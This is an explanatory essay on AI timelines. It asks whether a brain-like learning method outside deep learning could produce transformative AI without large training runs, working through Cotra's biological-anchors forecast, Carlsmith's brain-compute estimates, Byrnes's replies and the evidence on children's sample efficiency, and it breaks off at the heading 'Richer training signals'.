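# Could transformative AI come from outside deep learning, without large training runs?

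## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by automating most scientific research. Many forecasts of its arrival assume that it will be built with deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image generators, and that training it will take an enormous amount of computing power. The predicted date then depends on when somebody can afford that much.

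A small group of researchers might also find a method that learns as a person does, from a modest amount of experience and on hardware that many companies and universities already own. If the method were good enough, transformative AI would need no giant training run. Forecasts based on the price of computing power would then give too late a date, and people watching for ever larger data centres as a warning would see nothing unusual. The question is how likely this is between now and about 2041.

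### Training and its measurement

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky explained to lay readers that there are two ways to get a computer to do a task. A programmer can write out exact instructions, which works well for searching a database, or train a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. To teach a network to tell dogs from cats, researchers show it perhaps a million labelled photographs. After each batch of guesses, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes that change. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way. A training run is the whole computation, from random parameters to a finished model.

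Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A supercomputer that runs at 10^17 FLOP/s (a one followed by 17 zeros) takes about twelve days to perform 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

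Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a more exact definition of transformative AI than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she defined it as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition depends only on the software's effects, so a program that works like a brain would qualify on the same terms as a very large neural network.

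### How a compute-anchored forecast gives a date

A compute-anchored forecast predicts that transformative AI will arrive when the computation assumed necessary to train it becomes affordable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Forecasters of that generation typically asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra told Filan that such a computer would still need the right program, and that these forecasters had underestimated the cost of finding it.

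Cotra's own report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, added that cost. When she released it in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that its numbers were "very much in flux". It became the best-known forecast of its kind, and later models by Tom Davidson and the research group Epoch AI adopted its method for estimating the training requirement.

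Four quantities go into it: the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms shrink that need, the price of computation, and the money a developer will spend on one run. The forecast date is the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better algorithms.

The blogger Scott Alexander worked through the steps with round numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). If the training run needs 10^33 FLOP, it would have cost $10^16 in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. That is more money than exists. But Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. By 2040 each would have halved about eight times, cutting the cost by a factor of roughly 65,000, to $150 billion. She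 also expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. The budget would therefore overtake the cost in about 2040.

The price and spending terms extrapolate trends that anyone can look up. The need itself is much harder to estimate, since nobody has trained a transformative model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. As that has no single answer, she used six, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. Epoch AI published a guide to the report in 2022 with these central values:

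| Starting point | What training has to match | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | |
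| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Considerably more than the estimates above | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every word, while a program that plays the video game StarCraft may get none until the end of a ten-minute match. If the important tasks in science only yield feedback after months, each lesson takes far more computation. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone changes the neural-network estimates by a factor of 100,000.

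Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled the result as a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The median is later than 2040 in part because the forecast puts so much probability on transformative AI needing more than 10^33 FLOP. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040.

### What happened to the forecast

Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that its structure had held up surprisingly well. Progress since 2020 had come largely from bigger training runs, as Cotra assumed. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close to the actual figures, so she more or less foresaw the build-out of data centres.

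The error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%, according to a 2025 review by John Crox that drew on data from Epoch AI. Crox combines hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which is raw computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, which compounds to about 600-fold over five years. It grew 10.7-fold a year, which compounds to about 140,000-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast date was 2030.

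Cotra's rate rested mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. Over that period, the computation needed to match the oldest network fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which implies an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than they would on a transformative task. Alexander thought the image benchmark instead understated progress, because the task was easy and most of the obvious gains had already been made, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

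This matters here because a new method of learning would count as algorithmic progress in Cotra's scheme, and that is the term that failed. Still, the failure is poor evidence that new methods are coming, since the surplus progress came from improvements to deep learning itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had attacked the report on this ground. He expected a paradigm shift that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but engineers could in 1920. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no such shift had occurred. The nearest candidate was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computation while answering a question, but he did not think it was large enough to count. Yudkowsky also argued, more cautiously, that if deep learning would only pay off in the 2050s, people would probably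 find something else first, so the date should be earlier either way. That argument has held up better, though the speed-up came from deep learning rather than from an alternative to it.

### Where a new method fits

Cotra chose one giant training run as the route to a transformative system because she could estimate its cost, but she did not claim that such a system would be built that way. Epoch AI describes the resulting date as a "soft upper bound" because training one huge model by trial and error is an unusually brute-force approach, and a cleverer one could only bring the date forward. The bound is soft because a developer might have the computing power and still lack suitable data or training environments, which is partly why Cotra used the result as a central estimate.

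Cotra's model has little room for a new method, which is one of the cleverer routes. It estimates the computation needed with 2020 architectures and algorithms, so a learning principle discovered in 2033 cannot lower that estimate directly and can only enter as algorithmic progress. Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would take the training of a transformative model from impossible to "broadly feasible". But she also wrote, in a passage Alexander quotes, that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three parts of her model. She used a fixed rate for it, which leaves no room for a sudden jump. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later criticised her for using single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in prices, because ranges would have reflected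 the uncertainty more honestly.

The lifetime estimate is the closest in the table to a brain-like learner. Before Cotra's upward adjustments, it came to about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $10 million at 2020 prices. She gave it a weight of 5% and told Filan that it would take "a real break from how machine learning works", because the models people had trained always needed longer to learn a task than humans do. She also doubted it because, if a million dollars were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would very probably have done it already. That is a good argument against a cheap route through known methods, but it is much weaker against an undiscovered method, since investors can't fund a run that nobody knows how to set up.

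Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, stated this possibility most clearly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), where he listed it among the things that Cotra's model leaves out. He wrote that a breakthrough in algorithm design, "perhaps inspired by neuroscience", could produce AI that does nearly everything a human brain does without massive trial and error, and therefore much sooner than the model implies. He added that he saw no "particular reason to expect that to happen in the next 15 years".

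Karnofsky gave no probability for this. Someone who sees no particular reason to expect an event could give it a 1% chance or, at a stretch, 10%, and the difference matters considerably to anyone planning around these dates. He was more open to the idea in his summary of the report, where he found it hard to rule out that ingenuity would lead to transformative AI in some far more efficient way. His fifteen-year period ended in 2036. The same period counted from the end of 2026 ends in 2041.

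### What would count

"A different method" is a loose phrase, and an enthusiast could stretch it over almost any advance in AI. A development counts as the breakthrough in question only if it passes four tests:

1. The method is not deep learning. Its main way of learning or reasoning is something other than gradient descent in a many-layered network.
2. It is enough for transformative AI. A method that merely recognises images more cheaply, or wins at one kind of puzzle, fails.
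3. It needs no training run of the size that the forecasts assume. Cotra's neural-network estimates centre on 10^32 FLOP and upwards, so a method that needs 10^24 passes easily and one that needs 10^31 does not.
4. It arrives by about 2041, and arrival means a working transformative system. A paper that later turns out to contain the right idea is too little.

The first test excludes the most and is the most open to dispute. Someone who only wants to know whether the forecast dates are too late may not care whether a method that avoids large training runs is deep learning. The test prevents double counting, because the forecasts already include improvements within deep learning as algorithmic progress.

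Some cases are borderline. A new network design that learns by gradient descent fails the first test, however efficient it is, and belongs under algorithmic progress. A spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, also fails if gradient descent sets its parameters, but it could pass with a different learning rule. A brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain cell by cell, needs no training run because it copies what that brain has already learned, so it counts if it is fast and cheap enough to be transformative by 2041. An algorithm that a large language model invents counts as much as one from a human researcher, unless that model was already transformative, because deep learning would then have produced transformative AI first.

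## Estimating the compute needed to train a brain-like learner

Applying the third of these tests, that a method needs no giant training run, requires a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-like learner. This is a hypothetical program that uses the brain's learning principles without simulating its cells. Nobody has built one, so researchers start from the brain. They estimate how much it computes per second and multiply that by the time a person spends learning. Then they correct for the differences between brains and engineered software, which is the step they disagree about most.

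### How much the brain computes

The standard estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), written when he worked at Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can perform, given the right software. That amount may be more than necessary. He compares the approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are sufficient to cross the river, though a better engineer might manage with far fewer.

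Carlsmith put most weight on counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which one cell influences the next. He thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. The simplest model of a signal's effect on the receiving cell takes about one FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range across 10^11 neurons.

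This count leaves out the brain's slower chemical signals and its learning, which involves strengthening and weakening synapses, among other changes. Carlsmith guessed that neither would add much, because many of these processes are slow or imprecise compared with ordinary firing. But he named learning as a significant source of uncertainty, which matters here because a brain-like learner has to copy how the brain learns.

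Carlsmith then tried three other methods:

- **Matching a function.** An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith guessed that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times more, and that this task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He called his guesses "very made-up", and other values he considered give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.
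- **Physical limits.** Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain need not work through operations of that kind, so this is only a loose ceiling.
- **Communication.** The research group AI Impacts compared how quickly signals move around the brain with how quickly data moves around supercomputers. Its figures imply 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

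Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave a probability below 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The lower figure is his judgement, based on the middle of a main range from 10^13 to 10^17 on a logarithmic scale, though later writers often quote it as a measurement. He found the arguments for going below that range, such as redundancy among neurons, somewhat stronger than the arguments for going above it. Ten graphics cards at about $10,000 each could already perform 10^15 operations a second in 2020, so researchers lacked the software rather than the hardware.

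### The lifetime anchor and Cotra's correction

Getting from a speed to a training cost takes one multiplication. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to become an adult at peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This is the lifetime anchor. The length of childhood hardly affects it, because starting work at 16 would only halve the total.

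Cotra did not think researchers could train a transformative model with 10^24 FLOP, and she raised the median to about 10^27 for several reasons. Deep learning needs far more experience than a person gets. She estimated that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. An informal comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, also found that human products use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their biological counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought training a model was more like manufacturing a product than running one. Finally, babies may be born with a feel for faces, objects and language that a program would have to acquire. These reasons don't yield a precise multiplier, and she wrote that she chose 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily".

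Her other objection was that somebody would already have trained a transformative model if it were so cheap. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and many companies could have spent ten or even a thousand times as much on a model worth hundreds of trillions of dollars a year. The hypothesis also implied that the world economy could jump from 3% annual growth to 30% without any intermediate stage, which is rare for a new technology.

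Cotra accounted for this argument by setting the probability that less than 10^23 FLOP would suffice to roughly zero. She reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP by an amount that shrank as compute rose, and left those above 10^27 unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, compared with 10% of the distribution for short-horizon networks and under 5% of the others. Removing the low end raises the median, which probably explains why Epoch AI's guide lists the lifetime estimate as 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27.

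She gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%. This is her probability that the lifetime estimate describes what researchers could have done with the methods of 2020 and a few more years of work. She saw two ways this could be true and thought both unlikely. Either a program much smaller than the brain would be enough and could learn from very quick feedback, or researchers would rapidly find a way to train a large network on far less data. The 5% is not the probability that somebody discovers a new method by 2041, and we can infer little from it about how much compute such a method would need to run.

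### Byrnes's reply

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, considered what it would cost to train a brain-like learner. He assumed that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and that nobody understands this algorithm yet but somebody eventually will. He did not fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them. If they were true, he thought it plausible that training would cost less than $10 million, by which he meant a probability above about 25%.

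He began by rejecting the economic objection, because companies cannot use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The 30% of the distribution that Cotra removed therefore has to go back in.

The same reasoning removes the penalty for data. Cotra's evidence that models need hundreds or thousands of lifetimes of experience comes from deep learning. A program that learned the way the brain does should need about as much experience as a brain, regardless of why people need so little.

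Byrnes then objected to the penalty for human engineering, because he thought it counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into operations on a computer chip, and the resources a chip needs for those operations already reflect everything that makes chips worse than cells. Byrnes gave electricity as an example. If a chip performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, then 10^15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts. That figure already includes the chip's inefficiency, so it would make no sense to raise it to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artefacts are typically 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones.

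Finally, he argued that the correction should go the other way, and that a mature brain-like program would need far less than 10^24 FLOP. For instance, some circuits of neurons exist to produce a rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons wired in a loop, with a wave of activity circling it. A programmer could simulate all 30 cells and their connections, or could write one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ), which produces the same rhythm with almost no computation. Someone who understood what the brain's circuits are for could take many such shortcuts.

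If his assumptions hold, the first two steps follow, and they remove most of Cotra's case for a large correction. The point about double counting is also right, but it does not establish that 10^24 FLOP is enough for the first working system. Carlsmith estimated how much compute would suffice with the right software, and the first people to get a new method working will probably have a crude version of it. Byrnes accepted this and applied his low estimate only after a few years of improvement. He did not answer Cotra's point about inborn knowledge. The lifetime figure excludes the evolution that produced this knowledge, so a developer would have to rediscover it or use more compute for the program to learn it.

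The sine wave is a limited guide to the size of the saving, because Carlsmith did not assume a detailed simulation. His model of a synapse is already very simple, at between one and 100 FLOP per signal, so his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already includes some of the saving. Two estimates that he reports for the retina give a better idea of how much might remain. Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and calculated that a program written to do this would need 10^9 calculations a second. Deep networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. This gap of at least 10,000-fold supports Byrnes less strongly than it appears to, because the retina also does things that Moravec's program would not, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Only part of the gap is therefore a real saving, and nobody knows how much, even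 though the retina is small and well studied.

### What it would cost now

In 2020, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million. By mid-2025, 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000. At that price, the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $670,000, and Cotra's adjusted median of 10^27 FLOP about $670 million. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because developers pay different prices for chips and never use them at full speed. They also cover only one successful run and exclude salaries and failed attempts. Because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once, Byrnes expected that one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments.

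Deep learning training runs passed 10^24 FLOP some years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 in 2025. On Carlsmith's central figure, Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes. Developers seldom publish their training compute, but the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

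Deep learning's results so far count against the lifetime estimate for known methods. Cotra's numbers are in FLOP with 2020 methods, and algorithms have improved a great deal since then. If effective compute grew 140,000-fold in five years, as Crox calculated, the largest runs of 2025 were equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP in her units. That is the middle of the lifetime distribution, and the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. Deep learning has therefore gone through about half of the range in which it might have succeeded under the lifetime hypothesis.

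If a brain-like learner takes 10^24 FLOP to train, there is already a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the method needs. A university group could pay for a lifetime's worth of training out of a research grant, and a leading AI company could do hundreds of such runs at once. Once someone discovered the method, a lack of computing power would do very little to hold it back. The search is also easier now because researchers can afford to test ideas at the scale of a human lifetime. Hardly anyone could before about 2020, so it is not very surprising that nobody had got such a method to work by then.

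### Whether one graphics card is enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes later gave a 75% probability that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent about three years improving the method. He has since guessed that one consumer graphics card would even be enough to train such an AI from scratch.

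Byrnes reached this by revising Carlsmith's count. He thought the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, that most neurons fire about once every ten seconds, and that one FLOP per signal is plenty. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10^13. He then suggested dividing by roughly another 100, because a programmer who understood the algorithm could implement it directly. He gave this factor "without justification", but later added an example from video games. A program that reproduced every quirk of the 1990 Super Nintendo struggled on a computer with 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while rougher programs had run the same games well on computers more than 100 times slower than that one.

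Byrnes pointed out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. If the human ratio applies to a brain-like learner, any computer that can run it can also train it, though training at human speed would take 20 years. The table shows how long training would take on an RTX 4090 under different assumptions, and what it would cost to rent the same amount of computation.

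| Assumption | Training FLOP | Cost at mid-2025 prices | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, divided by 100 | 10^21 | $700 | 5 months |
| Byrnes's limit of 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 | $67,000 | 38 years |
| Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | $670,000 | 380 years |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | $67 million | 38,000 years |
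| Cotra's median after her correction | 10^27 | $670 million | 380,000 years |

Training on a single card is practical only in the first row, so the claim depends almost entirely on the unexplained factor of 100. Cotra had considered a program of that size, running on 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, as one way the lifetime hypothesis could be true. She thought it quite unlikely, because the program would have to be far more efficient than anything natural selection had produced. Byrnes replied in effect that silicon has advantages evolution never had. He thinks, for instance, that the cerebellum, which contains about half the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for how slowly nerve cells send signals.

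Memory is a separate difficulty. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so just storing that much would take about 4,000 cards.

Byrnes answered that the brain stores far fewer bits than it has synapses, at most about 10 gigabytes. He estimated that a compressed GPT-3 would take up 100 gigabytes and contain about 100 times as much general knowledge as any person, which would put a person's general knowledge at one gigabyte. He thought that this kind of knowledge fills about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount. The brain might need many synapses for each bit because it stores information in the same place where it calculates. A fact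 used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses, while a computer can keep one copy and look it up.

Byrnes has since weakened this answer. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his overall conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card he had chosen. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs in order to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to tell which few are worth keeping. Similarly, AI developers can get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. This spare capacity matters more for training a program than for running a finished one, which was the subject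 of his post.

The estimate also depends on how fast a card can read its memory. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a model with the brain's sparse wiring would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes a second, while an RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so it would take 100 cards. Byrnes had already argued in the post that a card could read ten gigabytes 100 times a second, and that most memories are probably inactive at any given moment. The commenter thought this missed the point, because the size of an efficient circuit has little to do with how much information it stores. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thought training would take about 1,000 cards because of memory, since compressing the brain's contents would increase the computation needed to use them.

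Training on one card therefore looks unlikely, at least for the first system. But the memory objection is much weaker against the broader claim that training would be cheap. The full 100 terabytes would fit on about 1,250 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each. At around $25,000 a card, buying them would cost about $30 million, and renting them for a few months would cost less. Many companies could afford that, though a hobbyist could not.

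### A working range

Training the first brain-like learner good enough to be transformative would plausibly take 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, most likely around 10^24 or 10^25. The low end is Byrnes's count of the brain's signals, without the extra factor of 100. The high end assumes the first version is so inefficient that it uses 1,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith's central figure implies. Cotra's median estimates for neural networks begin at roughly 10^31 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the high end, so the whole range passes the test.

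This range depends most on how closely the first working program matches the brain's efficiency. Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain's speed shifts the answer by a factor of 100 in either direction, but to adjust for the program's efficiency, Byrnes would divide by 100 and Cotra would multiply by 1,000. The first possibility Byrnes listed when considering how he might be badly wrong was that researchers would miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with brute force. They might still build a transformative system that way, but at 10^27 FLOP they would need the data centres of a leading AI company.

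## Explaining why people learn from so little data

The estimate of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP assumes that a program could learn from about as much experience as a person gets. People learn to talk, do science and run businesses from one lifetime's experience. The brain is a physical system that turns that experience into these abilities, so at least one procedure for doing this exists, and a computer could in principle carry it out.

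Steven Byrnes expects the brain's learning procedure to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome. He also expects it to be general, because people with the same unmodified brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

This existence argument doesn't show how long the search will take, and neuroscientists have been searching for decades. It also doesn't show what people already know or can do at birth. Whether anyone can copy the ability to learn from so little data without a large training run depends on where that ability comes from, and researchers have proposed four main sources.

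### The size of the gap

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, short pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of a word. That is about 225 billion words, or 4,500 times what the five-year-old has heard. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about 540,000 times what the child has heard. The leading American companies seldom publish their figures, but Bazin and colleagues describe trillions of words as typical in 2026.

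A five-year-old is a harsh comparison, since these models do many things that small children can't. At the same rate of listening, a 32-year-old would have heard about 320 million words, so GPT-3's text would amount to 700 lifetimes. Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes implies that a person takes in over two billion words. The models also know far more than any one person. Qwen3's training text, for example, covered 119 languages and dialects as well as computer code. This breadth explains part of the gap but not all of it, because a model trained on only as much text as one person takes in does not become as capable as a person.

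### Inborn knowledge

Perhaps children need little data because evolution has already given them much of what they would otherwise have to learn. Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Newborn spiders are ready to hunt, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

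This theory is harder to apply to people. Zador calls them an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and they have to learn subjects such as accountancy rather than inherit them. He thinks the genome supplies a scaffold for learning in people, as it does in other animals. For example, babies can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose faces they are.

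The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. It has roughly three billion base pairs, each holding one of four letters, or two bits. *Lost in translation* puts the total at about 6 × 10^9 bits, which is 750 megabytes. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a list of every connection in the cortex would take about 280 terabytes, nearly 400,000 times as much. The genome can therefore hold only rules for growing a brain. Zador named this mismatch in size the genomic bottleneck.

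*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much skill could pass through such a bottleneck. A small neural network served as the genome and a large one as the brain. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one returned the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network pair by pair. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the resulting connection strengths, used the small one to regenerate the large network, and repeated.

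Much of the networks' skill survived the compression. A network for reading handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters, and the "genome" used to regenerate it had 1,973. Before any further training, the regenerated network read 94% of digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. Another network played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start after about 3,500-fold compression.

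But the inherited skill generally did not help the networks learn faster. On a set of colour photographs, they started at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level. When the task changed from digits to items of clothing, they learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from nothing. Among the exceptions, a simulated cheetah adapted to stronger gravity sooner with a compressed network than with a direct copy of the trained one. On the whole, these experiments explain innate skills, such as a spider's ability to hunt at birth, better than they explain fast learning, such as a student learning chemistry in a year.

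Developers could also try to supply inborn knowledge by training a language model on artificial data before any real text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, did this with strings of nested brackets, which resemble clauses inside clauses, and with grids of symbols that change according to hidden rules. The extra training helped models that were then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, which is about as much as a child hears, but the benefit disappeared by a billion tokens. With total computation held fixed, the extra training never beat training only on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they were trained on real text. Stern and colleagues do not rule out artificial data in general, but nobody has yet found a kind that gives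 a language model the inborn knowledge a child may get from the genome.

### Whether evolution counts as training

If inborn knowledge is important, a sceptic can object that one lifetime is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, evolution was an enormous training run, which Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP, and a child's learning only refines the result. The fair comparison would then be between a child and a language model that has already been trained, which can also pick up a new task from a few examples.

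Byrnes replies that the genome is closer to code than to a trained model. He compares it to the fairly short program in which developers define a network, its learning rule and its goal, and he compares a person's lifetime to the training run that follows. The difference in size supports his view, since GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much as the entire genome, much of which deals with keeping cells alive. Programmers also write code without repeating anything like evolution's trial and error.

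This is a good argument against the idea that babies inherit a vast store of facts, but it is weaker evidence that the code is easy to find, because finding something short can still take a very long search. A random twelve-character password fits into twelve bytes, yet guessing it could take centuries. Researchers have advantages over evolution, which Shuvaev and colleagues describe as slow and inefficient because it has no gradient to follow. Researchers can reason about why an attempt failed, and they can look at a working brain. Nobody knows how much this shortens the search. If they did find the rules, including them in a program would add almost nothing to the cost of training it, so nearly all the expense would be in finding them.

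### A better learning rule

Byrnes thinks people learn from so little data mainly because of the cortex's learning algorithm. The cortex repeats a similar six-layered pattern across its surface, although different regions deal with sight, language and planning. He concludes that it runs more or less one general algorithm, which starts with almost no built-in knowledge. Of the possible explanations, this one would make human learning easiest to copy, because one discovery would cover every skill. It also leads most directly to a new paradigm, since the brain's learning rule might not be gradient descent.

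Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, takes the opposing view. He wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". On this view, the cortex and a language model both build a general model of the world by learning to predict it, and the remaining differences would come from scale or from other parts of the brain.

Byrnes answers that a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let someone write a program that does everything a cortex can do, but existing theories have produced only toy models. Millidge's supporters could say that a large language model is already that program, or nearly, but such a program should not need hundreds of lifetimes of text. Two systems can learn similar things at very different speeds, so similar representations don't show that they share a learning rule.

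Comparing network designs gives another argument for Millidge's side. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each word can draw directly on every earlier word. The RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based models replace much of this with mechanisms that need less computation, such as a running summary of the text so far. At equal scale, they perform about as well as transformers. If such different designs perform similarly, data and scale may be what limits performance, in which case a cleverer design would add little.

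The limit could just as well come from what the designs have in common. They all learn by gradient descent, usually to predict the next word of similar text, so comparing them can't show what a different learning rule would do. The designs also don't all tie. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, which are measured curves relating a model's performance to its size, data and training computation, found that transformers pulled ahead of the older LSTM design. The near-ties are therefore good evidence against large gains from another variation on the transformer, but almost no evidence about a different way of learning.

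### Richer training signals

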